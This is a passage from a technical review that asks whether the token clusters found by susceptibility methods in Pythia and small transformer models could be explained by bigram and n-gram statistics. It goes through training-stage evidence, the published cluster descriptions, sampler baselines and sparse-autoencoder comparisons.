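If models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones late, tokens could separate at different times without any new mechanism. Chang and colleagues measured an age of acquisition for each token in context, defined as the logarithm of the step at which its smoothed loss curve fell halfway from chance to its minimum. Token frequency alone explained 76.3% of the variance in this age. Adding 5-gram probability explained only another 0.1%, as did adding context length.

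The definition of age of acquisition probably favours frequency. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance corresponds to a loss of 15.6 bits. A token that makes up 5% of the text has a loss of 4.3 bits once the model has learned its frequency. If its loss eventually falls to 2 bits, the halfway mark is 8.8 bits, so learning the frequency is enough to pass it. For common tokens, the age of acquisition mostly reflects when the model learns unigram frequencies and can miss what it later learns about context.

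Chang and colleagues also found that tokens with improbable 5-grams appeared to be learned slightly early, because the models never learned some of them. Of the 122 examples in both the least probable 1% and the earliest 1%, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. They warn that different strategies can produce the same loss, so a loss curve cannot show which mechanism is behind a prediction.

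Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, date each token by its largest drop instead. They model the loss of token $i$ at step $a$ as

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic S-curve. The loss falls by $\Delta_i$ to a final level $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$, $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the fall is, and the learning time $\tau_i$ is its midpoint. They fitted this curve to tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, and published a million of the loss trajectories.

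Wang, Yang and colleagues found that average learning time fell strongly as token frequency rose. It also rose steadily with the amount of context a prediction needs, which they measured as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full-context performance. This trend continued to contexts of more than 256 tokens. Code was learned later than books and general web text. But they report averages for one property at a time, so their results do not show whether frequency still matters among tokens that need equally long contexts. A single S-curve also gives only one learning time for a token whose loss drops twice, first when the model learns the token's frequency and again when it learns to use the context.

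Learning times have a long tail, with some tokens' main drop coming very late. Some of this late learning still involves n-grams. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that n-gram statistics computed before training predict when Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters learn particular facts. In the two smaller models, the weight shifts from unigrams to longer n-grams during training. At the final checkpoints, trigrams have 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of unigrams.

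### Broad categories before narrow ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that transformers learn global statistics first and local ones last. By "global" they mean that a category is broad, not that a dependency spans a long distance, so the result may only appear to reverse the usual order.

Their artificial language has four categories of 40 tokens each, and every string takes one token from each, in the order M, N, P, Q. A filler token, unrelated to the others, comes at the start or end. P and Q each divide into halves and then quarters, and a token from one quarter of P can precede only tokens from the matching quarter of Q. The model had one layer and one attention head, and represented each token with four numbers. Its representations separated P from Q by step 24,000, the halves by step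 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000, out of 150,000 steps. The same order appeared in the predictions of 100 further models, and again when the researchers rearranged the categories in six ways and trained ten models on each arrangement.

In the main version of this language, the token immediately before Q determines which quarter of Q can follow, so the last thing the model learned was a bigram statistic. A model that predicts only that some Q token comes next, with equal probability on all 40, has a loss of 3.7. Narrowing the prediction to the correct quarter leaves 10 candidates and lowers the loss to 2.3. Token frequency can't explain the delay, because every token in the four categories is equally common.

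Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's result fits with early bigram learning, but it shows that a model can learn a rough version of a bigram table long before it learns the details. The model's very small size may exaggerate the delay, since four numbers leave little room to distinguish similar tokens. A model trained on real text could still go through the same sequence on a smaller scale, with broad groups splitting late as its bigram predictions sharpen.

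### An n-gram can change its circuit

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to German text. They collected 189 German trigrams that the finished model predicts well only when this neuron is active. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the loss on these trigrams rose when they fixed the neuron at its average value on English text.

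The model learned both the trigrams and the German neuron around checkpoint 10, but until about checkpoint 30, disabling the neuron barely changed the loss on the trigrams. The effect then grew until disabling the neuron more than doubled that loss, even though the model's normal performance on the trigrams had barely improved over the same period. Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depend on the neuron, so their results show that such a change can happen, but not how often it does.

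The predictions stayed almost the same while their dependence on one component changed greatly, and so presumably did their susceptibilities. A group could therefore appear late even if it consists of n-grams that the model had known since early in training. In the small attention-only model, predictions could similarly come to depend on different heads.

### The five stages of the small model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the training of the 3-million-parameter model that the embryology study later used. At each checkpoint they estimated how degenerate the weights were, or roughly how many ways the weights could change without raising the loss. They treated plateaus in this estimate as boundaries between stages and looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

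| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Prediction from common bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Prediction from longer n-grams, and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The evidence for the first stage comes from comparing the model's predictions with a table of bigram frequencies. The mismatch was smallest near step 900, at 0.3 nats above the minimum possible (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). In the second stage, LM2, the model improved markedly on common 3-grams and 4-grams. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that models of this type also learn skip n-grams, which have gaps in them, at this point. The stages overlap to some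 extent. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads had already started to work together during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it.

Removing the model's information about position began to hurt its predictions only in LM2. At step 900, the model predicts much as a bigram table would and makes little use of position. It is therefore a rough, real example of a model that predicts each token only from the one before it, so its susceptibilities are a natural place to look for groups that bigrams alone can produce.

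### What the susceptibilities do at each stage

The coloured stripes that Wang and colleagues saw in the embryology study had barely begun to form by step 900. If bigram prediction were enough to produce the stripes, they should have been clear by then.

But two things limit what we can infer from their absence. The first is that the measurement covers only attention heads, and this model can learn bigrams without them, through a direct path from the current token's representation to the output. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without attention layers learned bigram statistics. If the heads contribute little at step 900, their susceptibilities will do little to separate tokens into groups. The heads could still take over part of the bigram prediction later.

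The other reason is that colouring by eight broad patterns would not reveal groups made of single bigrams. The plot could contain thousands of tight clumps, one for each common bigram, and still look mixed. Comparing the spread within bigrams to the spread between them, at step 900 and at the end of training, would show whether such clumps exist.

Between steps 900 and 9,000, the average susceptibilities of several patterns changed quickly. Word starts moved to one end of the long axis and word endings to the other. Blank-space tokens began to shift around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 some had split off from the main body. Most of these changes happened while the model was learning longer n-grams and starting to use position, before induction heads had formed. The timing therefore gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate mechanism for these patterns.

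Induction tokens separated later. Their average susceptibilities were small until about step 2,000, rose slowly, and then began to rise fast some time before step 10,000. The plot showed no stripes across its short axis at step 9,000, but they were obvious at step 17,500. Wang and colleagues confirmed this without the plot by measuring the share of variance among induction tokens that lies along the second principal component, which rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between these two checkpoints. The induction tokens also moved along this component relative to other tokens, so the larger share is not just due to less variance in other directions. The shift is clear but involves a small part of the response, since more than 93% of the induction tokens' variance still lies along other components.

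### How much late separation can show

The late separation of induction tokens is good evidence against the simplest bigram account. The model had learned common bigrams by step 900, but 8,000 steps later the induction tokens, which by definition do not complete common bigrams, were still mixed in with the rest. They separated as induction heads formed, along a direction in which the previous-token and induction heads stand out. Anyone who attributes the separation to common bigrams would have to explain why the heads began to respond differently to these tokens at that point.

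Rare bigrams are harder to rule out as a confound. The mismatch of 0.3 nats at step 900 is an average over contexts, so errors on uncommon pairs could be much larger. If the model matched the bigram table exactly in nine contexts out of ten, the mismatch in the remaining tenth would average 3 nats, which means probabilities about 20 times too low. The induction tokens come from uncommon pairs, and models tend to learn uncommon patterns late. Some of these tokens might therefore have separated between steps 9,000 and 17,500 because the model was learning the pairs themselves, whether or not they had occurred earlier in the text.

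The loss on first occurrences could help distinguish these explanations. When a rare pair first appears in a context, an induction head has no earlier copy to use, so any improvement must come from what the model has learned about the pair or the wider text. If the loss on first occurrences hardly changed between steps 9,000 and 17,500 while the loss on repeats fell sharply, late learning of rare pairs would be an unlikely cause of the separation. If both fell together, the timing would fit either explanation.

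The circuit could change even if the loss on first occurrences stayed steady. In Pythia-70M, the trigrams came to depend on a new component with little effect on the loss. Checking for such a change requires comparing the susceptibilities of first occurrences and repeats as well as their losses.

More checkpoints would also help, because the published plots skip from step 9,000 to step 17,500, an interval that covers almost all of LM4. The stage boundaries also fall at slightly different steps in the other three versions of the model. If the induction tokens separated earlier in the versions whose induction heads formed earlier, the evidence linking the two would no longer depend on a single match in timing.

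## How many of the published groups could be explained by a token and the one before it?

Gordon and colleagues found the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M at a single checkpoint, so timing cannot help test them. But they published descriptions of nearly all the clusters, and 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters. A sceptic can use these to judge whether the predicted token and the one before it would be enough to define each cluster.

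### What the clusters contain

The clusters are numbered C1 to C510, and most belong to one of five categories. Grammar covers articles, modal verbs and prepositions; mathematics covers operators, exponents and variable names; code covers items such as HTML tags and braces; and formatting covers newlines, indentation and quotation marks. In the fifth category, "Bigrams", nearly every member of a cluster has the same token $y$ and the same token or short phrase before it, such as "States" after "United", "on" after "based" or "the" after "that". This category also includes longer phrases such as "as well as".

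Gordon and colleagues expected such clusters, since the simplest example of a mode is an absolute bigram, a pair of tokens that only ever occur together. They suggest that the model processes these sequences "as atomic units" because the continuation is highly deterministic. This explanation fits "United States" but not "that the" or "a new", since many other words could follow "that" or "a".

At least 36 of the 510 clusters are labeled as bigrams. A separate table of examples counts four more as bigrams, though the full list labels them differently. For instance, the full list puts "such as" under grammar and "to the" under code. These four bring the total to 40, or 8% of the clusters. But the bigram label leaves out many similar cases. For example, "been" after "have", "has" or "had" is labeled as grammar, and "com" after a full stop is labeled as code.

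A broader count would include every description that names what comes immediately before the token. About two thirds of the fifty entries from C251 to C300 do so. This figure includes easily recognised classes of token, such as digits and newlines, but not vaguer phrases like "after purpose/use descriptions", and some of the judgements were borderline. It doesn't mean that two thirds of the clusters are only bigrams, because a description gives a pattern that the members share, which may not be the pattern the model uses.

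Many clusters also have little variety in the predicted token $y$. Of the twelve regions that Gordon and colleagues mark on their main plot, seven have only one predicted token, and the average cluster has the same token entropy as two to four equally common tokens. They acknowledge that their low-level clusters depend on local features such as "what character precedes this one?", and that even their most abstract examples are "still quite low-level". Their list of higher-level clusters includes digits after a minus sign and comparison words after "is".

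The 30-example samples were meant to check whether each cluster has a single theme. In seven of the twelve clusters, more than 90% of the examples fit the theme. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but a cluster made of one bigram would also score 100%.

### Bigrams that appear in more than one cluster

The bigram category also contains some of the best evidence against the strictest bigram account. If a token's vector depended only on that token and the one before it, all occurrences of a bigram would share one vector and could not fall into different clusters. But "United States", "associated with", "that the" and "for example" each have two clusters, and the digit 3 after `**`, which marks an exponent, appears in the descriptions of four clusters.

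Some of these splits may come from the clustering procedure, which starts from random seeds and can cut one cloud of points into several pieces. Two clusters have identical descriptions, the "d" in legal citations such as "F.2d", and two others both consist of the row of tildes between Hacker News comments. There are therefore probably fewer than 510 distinct patterns. Even an arbitrary cut requires some variation among a bigram's occurrences, but that variation could be slight and unrelated to how the text uses the phrase.

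"To the" is a more convincing case. One of its clusters comes from rounding problems in mathematics, and the other from technical and legal documents. The model seems to respond differently to the same pair in different kinds of text. A slightly longer n-gram could explain the difference, since a rounding problem is likely to have a number just before "to the". The model may also have detected the type of document.

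### One token in different clusters

Gordon and colleagues argue that if the clusters reflected only surface identity, all occurrences of a token would stay together. They give examples of tokens that don't:

| Token | Uses in different clusters | What usually comes just before |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication; italics | A number or variable; a space or a word |
| Slash | Date; web address or file path | A number; a domain or folder name |
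| Opening bracket | Function call; multiple-choice option | A one-letter function name; a question mark or a gap |
| Dollar sign | Start of a LaTeX formula; end of one | Ordinary text; a symbol, digit or bracket |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; hexadecimal number | A colon or full stop; the "x" in "0x" |
| Double quotation mark | Opening; closing | A space; a word or punctuation mark |

In every row, the preceding token would separate most of the cases, and for "00" it would separate practically all of them. In the published sample of the multiple-choice cluster, nearly every example includes a question mark followed by "(a)". These examples do rule out an account based only on the identity of $y$, but a model that saw one token back could produce the same splits. (For the slash, Gordon and colleagues also cite a cluster of fraction bars, but the full list describes that cluster, C224, as the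 digits that come after the slash.)

Some of the examples may not involve the same token. Pythia's tokenizer usually joins a space to whatever follows it, so a bracket, asterisk, dollar sign or quotation mark after a space is a different token from the same character after a letter. The plot that separates opening from closing quotation marks includes every token that contains one, even if the token also contains a comma or full stop. Opening marks usually follow a space and closing marks usually don't, so much of the separation could come from token identity. Wang and colleagues warn that the tokenizer may substantially influence the structure a model learns. Repeating the plot for one exact token would show how much of the separation remains.

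The full stop is a better test. Gordon and colleagues contrast decimal points after 0 in scientific papers with full stops after variable names in mathematics problems, which are easy to distinguish by the preceding token. The full list contains a closer pair, C94 and C23. C94 consists of full stops that end a sentence after a number, mostly in mathematics problems. C23 consists of full stops after numbers in the same source, and the taxonomy classifies it under decimals. If that is right, the two clusters share the token, the kind of token before it and the source. The next step would be to compare only the full stops that follow the digit 0 in both clusters. If they remained separate, the model would have to be using earlier context, such as whether an equals sign or a minus sign came before the 0.

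### Different tokens in the same cluster

The other half of the argument against surface identity is that different tokens with the same function share a cluster. For example, C58 contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w where they follow an asterisk in mathematics problems. Gordon and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats these letters as "computationally equivalent" in that position.

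A bigram model would not automatically give the letters the same vector, because the loss still depends on which letter comes next. But an algorithm generated these problems, and if it chose variable names roughly at random, each letter would be about equally likely after an asterisk. A model could then learn one response for all of them from bigram statistics alone. The letters are also not all grouped together, since s and t after an asterisk share a separate cluster and z has its own. Exponents divide similarly, with 4, 5, 6 and 7 together in C143 and 2 in clusters of its own.

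The grammatical examples have a similar weakness. C63 groups "will", "must", "should" and "would" after subjects, but modal verbs follow a subject in most sentences, so the context adds little beyond the words themselves. Bigram statistics already contain information about grammatical classes, because words of the same class tend to have the same neighbours. C11 is supposed to contain prepositions after passive verbs, but its published sample includes "course of business" and "with special reference to". Its 7,071 members look more like prepositions in general.

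Another example is C509, which groups capitalised words such as "In", "It" and "Since". In one table they come at the start of a line, and in the full list they come after full stops. Either way, the capital letter and the previous token would be enough to identify them.

Ordinal words after "the" are harder to explain. According to their descriptions, clusters C223 and C413 both include "second" and "third" after "the" in mathematics problems. C223 also includes words such as "smallest" and "biggest", while C413 is specific to questions about derivatives. Neither the bigram nor the source would account for this split.

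A trigram might still distinguish derivative problems from questions about the size of values. The sampled value questions contain "is the second biggest value", and another cluster in the list consists of "the" after "be" in definitions of derivatives. If derivative problems tend to have "be the second" where value questions have "is the second", a model using the two preceding tokens could often distinguish them. The fair comparison would keep only cases where those two tokens are the same.

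### The source of the text

Fifteen of the fifty descriptions from C251 to C300 mention the mathematics problems, although those problems supplied only one thirteenth of the tokens. The problems have highly repetitive formats, so short phrases predict much of what comes next. The sampling may also give them too much influence, because Gordon and colleagues weighted all the sources equally, whatever their share of the training data. Web-crawl text makes up 18% of the Pile, according to a figure Baker and colleagues cite, but less than 8% of this sample.

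Document source is a confound because it is related to both how a token is used and which tokens surround it. Asterisks used for multiplication come mostly from mathematics problems and those used for italics from scientific writing, so a split between them could reflect the asterisk's function, the preceding token or the kind of document. The same problem arises with C411, which contains "will" in research grant descriptions, apart from the main cluster of modal verbs. The sampled phrases include "this experiment will", "this proposal will" and "Aim 3 will". The model may treat statements about planned research differently, or it may respond to a few nouns common in grant applications.

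If the model recognises the type of document, it is using context from more than one preceding token, like the neuron for German text in Pythia-70M. But recognising a type of document is much less specific than recognising a function call or a closing quotation mark.

Comparisons within a source avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues found two clumps for the slash within Hacker News, and two for the same head within the Enron emails. In the emails, slashes in web addresses form one clump, and slashes in dates and in names like "Kay Mann/Corp/Enron" form the other. Source alone cannot explain either split, though the preceding token still could.

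Differences between sources can also come from token counts alone. Baker and colleagues asked why one head responds more negatively than another to computer code. They attributed about a third of the gap in negative susceptibility to the space token, which occurred 43,000 times in their sample of code and 16,000 times in a sample from Hacker News.

### Three cases that need more context

For some clusters, a good prediction clearly requires more than the last token, but that doesn't show that the cluster itself depends on the extra context.

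C217 is supposed to contain the names in closing HTML tags, which come after `</` and have to match a tag opened earlier. But most of the closing tags in its published sample are `</a>`, which ends a link, so the cluster may largely consist of one common bigram. At least four of the 30 examples aren't tags but the letter "b" in citation keys such as "[@b18-viruses". Gordon and colleagues count these as part of the theme when they score 28 of the 30 as correct. They have a different preceding token and no tag to close, so neither the bigram nor tag matching explains why they are in the cluster. C426 is also mixed, with names from both opening and closing tags. It would be informative to compare closing tags whose opening tag is in the context with those whose opening tag came before the context began, because the model can use the opening tag only in the first case.

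C465 contains newlines from court opinions with limited line length, where a newline comes after whatever word reaches the margin. The preceding word is almost no help in predicting these newlines, and a model that predicted them well would need to keep track of the length of the line. However, the newlines in most other clusters follow punctuation, digits or code, so "a newline after an ordinary word" might be enough to set C465 apart. Line length would be a better explanation if newlines after the same word had different vectors depending on whether the line was full.

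C250 contains the answers "True" and "False" in mathematics problems. They come after a newline, but so do numerical answers and new questions, so to predict them the model has to use the preceding question, such as "Is b composite?". But a bigram model, which uses only the previous token, could also give the two answers similar vectors, because both follow the same token in the same source and are probably about equally common there. Placing "True" after a question that asks for a number would break the link with the question, but it would also make the token much more surprising, which can itself change the length of the vector.

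### The control built into the induction pattern

The induction pattern is the only token pattern with a partial control for bigrams. It excludes pairs whose second token follows the first more than 5% of the time, as well as a dozen very common tokens, including the space, the comma, "the" and "to". This removes pairs like "of the", which recur in almost any long text and which a model can predict without using an earlier copy.

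But 5% is a generous limit. The small model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so random guessing would give each token a probability of 0.02%, and a pair at the limit is 250 times as likely as chance. A perfect bigram table would have a loss of 3.0 on the second token of that pair, compared with 8.5 for guessing. The probabilities are also averages over the whole Pile, so a pair can be rare overall but common in patents or emails. Baker and colleagues estimated these probabilities from samples, so the estimates are least reliable for rare tokens.

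The rule does not cover longer n-grams either. The small model splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". Even if "ength" rarely follows "vel", it is close to certain after "wa" and "vel" together. A second occurrence of the word could count as an induction pattern even though a trigram table would predict its ending at the first occurrence.

Repetition can also help a model predict tokens without an induction head. A token that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again, whatever comes before it, so a model that raised the probability of every earlier token would also do better on induction patterns. To control for this, the comparison should include tokens that appeared earlier but after a different token.

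The bigger problem is that the rule removes common pairs from the induction group but leaves them among the other tokens. So when the two groups separate in a plot, they differ in how common their pairs are as well as in whether the pairs repeat. The same limits should apply to both groups, so that uncommon pairs with an earlier copy are compared with uncommon pairs without one.

This control does not cover the 510 clusters. Gordon and colleagues use the induction pattern to colour their plot, but their taxonomy of clusters has no category for it. The published examples show only a line or two of text around each token, which would leave out most earlier copies of a pair. Some clusters could therefore contain many repeated pairs without their descriptions showing it.

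### Clusters made from gradients

Token identity also dominates the results of a related method. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues grouped tokens in context by the gradient of the loss, the direction in which each token would push the model's weights. Gordon and colleagues say this method would be formally related to clustering by susceptibilities if the loss had no flat directions around the trained weights. They quote Michaud, Liu and colleagues' observation that "most clusters involve the prediction of the same token".

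The mathematics of the loss makes this unsurprising. Since the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ minus the one-hot vector of the correct token, the dot product of the gradients for two tokens in context, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, is

$$p\cdot p' - p_{y'} - p'_y + \mathbf{1}[y=y']$$

Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others. If $y$ and $y'$ are the same, the dot product is about $0.04-0.2-0.2+1=0.64$, and the two logit gradients point in almost the same direction. If they differ, the dot product is close to zero. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on how the weights affect the logits in each context, but tokens with the same $y$ start out strongly similar regardless of which mechanism predicts them.

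Susceptibilities inherit part of this bias, because the gradient of the token's loss appears in one of the terms that determine them. They seem to group different tokens together more often, with clusters of prepositions, months and variable names, but the two studies used different clustering procedures, which may explain the difference. Applying both measures to the same tokens in the same model, with the same clustering procedure, would give a fairer comparison. One of the exceptions that Gordon and colleagues mention is a gradient cluster of newlines in text with limited line length, much like C465. Finding these newlines with both measures makes it less likely that the cluster is an accident of either one, but a newline after an ordinary word would stand out in both.

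## What do the published baselines and replications rule out?

Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 clusters with a cruder sampler's results, random sets of tokens, larger models and another interpretability method. Wang and colleagues had already repeated their plots on four versions of the small model. These checks make it very unlikely that the groups are accidents of one model or one run. They are much weaker evidence against n-gram explanations, because none holds the preceding token fixed.

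### Gaussian noise in place of loss-guided sampling

Gordon and colleagues replaced the usual sampler with plain Gaussian noise by setting $n\beta$ to zero, and kept the model, the 780,000 tokens in context and the clustering procedure the same. Both the clusters and the share of variance that the heads have in common changed.

| | Usual sampler | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
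| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Mean token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |

If no token belongs to two clusters, the clusters from the usual sampler covered about 64% of the tokens and those from Gaussian noise about 21%. With the usual sampler, opening and closing quotation marks occupied separate regions of the plot, as did `<` at the start of an opening HTML tag and `</` at the start of a closing tag. With Gaussian noise, the quotation marks were no longer separated, and there was one cluster of `</` and none of `<`.

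The shape of the loss around the trained weights contributes to the groups. If the groups reflected only how a trained network reacts to having its weights perturbed, the two samplers should have produced similar clusters. They didn't, and for each component the two sets of susceptibilities have only a low to moderate correlation.

But the loss of a model that had learned only a table of word pairs would also have a shape. In such a model, either sampler would give all occurrences of a pair the same vector, but the choice of sampler could still change which pairs have similar vectors, and therefore which clusters appear. So the comparison could have come out as it did even if the model did not use wider context.

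The distinctions that disappeared are also fairly superficial. `<` and `</` are different tokens, so the identity of $y$ is enough to separate them. Opening and closing quotation marks differ mostly in whether a space comes before them. The usual sampler detects these differences better, but that does not make them differences in wider context.

Sampling error could also explain part of the gap. Gaussian noise moves the weights freely in directions that the loss would otherwise restrict, so the per-token losses probably fluctuate more, and 400 draws may give a rougher estimate. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that cluster quality has no clear measure. Repeating both measurements with more draws would show whether the Gaussian clusters become more numerous and more varied.

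*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether the usual sampler, SGLD, is little more than Gaussian noise, using Pythia-1B on a task that requires closing nested brackets. In a typical step, the loss gradient term was about 100,000 times smaller than the random noise, but removing it still changed the results. When all the weights moved, the sampled models' average loss on the closing brackets was 10.56 with the gradient term and 11.59 without it, compared with 1.38 for the trained model.

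This supports treating the two samplers as different, but these draws had also lost nearly all of the model's predictive ability, since guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The tether in that run was very weak, with $\gamma=0.1$. When Ji and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 100, every run still left the region in which they counted the model's predictions as preserved. Gordon and colleagues used $\gamma=300$ on a much smaller model, so that result may not carry over to their work. Reporting the average loss over the draws would show how far the sampled models had moved from the model being studied.

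### Random sets of tokens and larger models

Gordon and colleagues next measured the conductance of the Pythia-14M clusters in graphs built from the susceptibilities of larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters had conductances significantly below 1 in every model, so they kept some internal cohesion, while random sets of tokens had conductances of about 1.

This is good evidence against sampling noise. Errors from a few hundred draws of Pythia-14M's weights should not recur in a different network with its own draws. But a bias that works the same way in every model could recur. If tokens group by the strength of their response, and that strength depends on how hard they are to predict, similar groups could appear in larger models, because tokens that are hard for the small model to predict are often hard for larger ones too.

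Random sets are an easy baseline to beat. A cluster of average size contains 976 of the 780,000 tokens, or 0.13%. In a random set of that size, about 0.13% of the edge weight at its members would lead to other members, so its conductance would be about 0.999. Grouping tokens by any property that makes them somewhat more likely to be neighbours will lower the conductance. The set of all commas would probably have lower conductance than a random set, and so would the set of every "the" that follows "of". A harder comparison would use sets of the same size whose members share a predicted token, or a predicted token and the one before it.

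Gordon and colleagues also clustered each of the five larger models separately. They found between 241 and 358 clusters per model, and most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. They suggest that the counts fell because larger models are harder to sample, because distances are noisier with up to 410 components, or because larger models respond to more modes. On the bigram account, the counts could also have fallen because larger models make more use of context. They would then treat occurrences of the same token pair less alike, which could spread out a tight bigram group. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

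### Four versions of the small model

The four versions of the small model share an architecture and training distribution but differ in their initial weights and the order of their training batches. Their plots have broadly the same layout, which therefore doesn't depend on one particular starting point. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Baker and colleagues that susceptibilities on induction patterns can be used to identify the heads of the induction circuit in each version, so susceptibilities carry information about what particular heads do.

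According to Baker and colleagues, the structure in their susceptibilities separates induction heads from "multigram" heads, which handle n-grams. A method that reliably detects n-gram heads should produce some token groups based on n-grams.

Agreement between models can't settle how many of the token groups simple corpus statistics explain. All the models compared were trained on the Pile, so "States" followed "United" equally often for all of them. Changing the initial weights, the batch order or the model's size doesn't change the corpus statistics, so the replications can't rule out an explanation based on them. Models may even agree most readily on simple statistics, as Chang and colleagues' five GPT-2 models did. A more informative replication would change the statistics by training or measuring the models on altered text.

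### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Gordon and colleagues found that 259 of their 510 clusters (50.8%) match one of these features, which they take as evidence that their method and sparse autoencoders recover similar structure.

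No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the clusters were compared with features from existing Pythia-70M autoencoders for layers 2 to 4, each with 32,768 features. For up to 30 examples per cluster, Pythia-70M was run on a window of about 60 tokens around the predicted token $y$. A feature counted as active if its value at $y$ was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values across the window. It matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. The test of whether a matching feature was specific to its cluster was how often it was active on $y$ in 20 randomly chosen other clusters. Almost all of these baseline rates were below 5%.

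Chance is not a plausible explanation for the matches. If a feature had a 10% chance of being active in each example, it would be active in at least 24 of 30 examples less than once in a billion billion tries, and there were fewer than 100,000 features to search.

The susceptibility concerns the prediction of $y$, which a transformer makes at the position before $y$. But Gordon and colleagues scored the features at the position of $y$ itself, where the network has already read $y$ as an input. A feature that detected only the identity of $y$ would therefore pass the test for any cluster with a single predicted token.

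The baseline wouldn't expose a feature that only detects particular tokens, because the baseline comes mostly from clusters of other tokens. According to the published descriptions, about a dozen of the 510 clusters consist of "the", so a feature active on every "the" and nothing else would have a baseline rate of only 2% or 3%. The cluster of "True" and "False" answers has a similar problem. Its matching feature was active in 90% of the examples and had a baseline rate of 0.2%, as one would expect from a detector for those two words.

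The full list of matches suggests that this happened. Layer-4 feature 18242 matches four clusters of "the" or "The": two at the start of a line, one after "that" and one after "to". Other clusters of "the" match other features, so the autoencoders may also distinguish "is the" from "be the", but that would still be a distinction between bigrams.

Some matches are harder to interpret. Feature 1074 in layer 3 matches five clusters:

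- the letter "D" in the name of a function
- "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem
- the variable "v" after "Let"
- the LaTeX command "usepackage"
- a separator in Enron email addresses

These have no obvious pattern in common. The feature may respond to something the descriptions miss, but a match doesn't guarantee that both methods found the pattern in the cluster's description. Gordon and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence.

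A stricter version would score each feature at the position before $y$ and take the baseline from other occurrences of the same $y$. The two clusters of "to the" would be a good first test. The cluster from rounding problems matches feature 18437 in layer 3, and the cluster from technical and legal documents matches the "the" feature described above. If feature 18437 were rarely active on "to the" in the legal documents, it would have to depend on something besides the pair of tokens, though perhaps only on a slightly longer n-gram.

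### What an untrained network would add

Another way to test an interpretability method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose weights were random. In some versions, they gave each random weight matrix the mean and variance of the trained one to preserve the scale of the weights.

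They then had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested whether the explanation helped the model identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The gap was wider in the smaller models, including Pythia-70M, and the trained and random curves overlapped in the largest. Features from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens. Features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

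Untrained networks can produce both token groups and interpretable features. The forum post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reports that token activations formed clusters in every model tested, and faster in the untrained ones.

These results concern activations, not susceptibilities, but they weaken one argument for the 510 clusters. A coherent theme with a short description isn't evidence of a learned mechanism if a random network can produce the same thing. Some measures do differ between trained and random networks. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how strongly each output feature of a network component depends on each input feature, and finds that these dependencies are always substantially sparser in trained networks. If susceptibilities reflect computation, they should also differ between trained and random networks.

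The gradient of the loss suggests that the bias towards grouping by $y$ that affects gradient clusters would be close to its maximum in an untrained model. Such a model gives every token a tiny probability, so tokens with the same $y$ would have nearly identical logit gradients. The leading term of the susceptibility vanishes at the minimum that a trained model has reached, but it would remain in an untrained model and could sort tokens by identity without any learning.

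Average susceptibilities are small early in training, but token groups could still form, because the clustering procedure rescales each column to a variance of one, which would magnify small responses and any noise in them. The usual sampler would also start to train the network, because its loss is still easy to reduce. Using Gaussian noise instead would avoid this problem, but the trained network would need Gaussian noise too for the comparison to be fair.

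Any cluster that appeared in both networks would need no learned mechanism. A cluster that appeared only in the trained network would depend on something the network had learned, but that could be just bigrams. A better baseline for testing the n-gram confound is a partly trained model that predicts from bigrams and little else, such as the small model at step 900.

Heap and colleagues used another control that would be useful here. They kept the trained weights but gave the model a fresh random vector for every input token, so even two occurrences of the same word had different vectors. Applied to susceptibilities, this control would remove the information in the context while leaving $y$ in the loss. Any group that remained would not depend on the preceding token or anything earlier.

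### Controls for the preceding token

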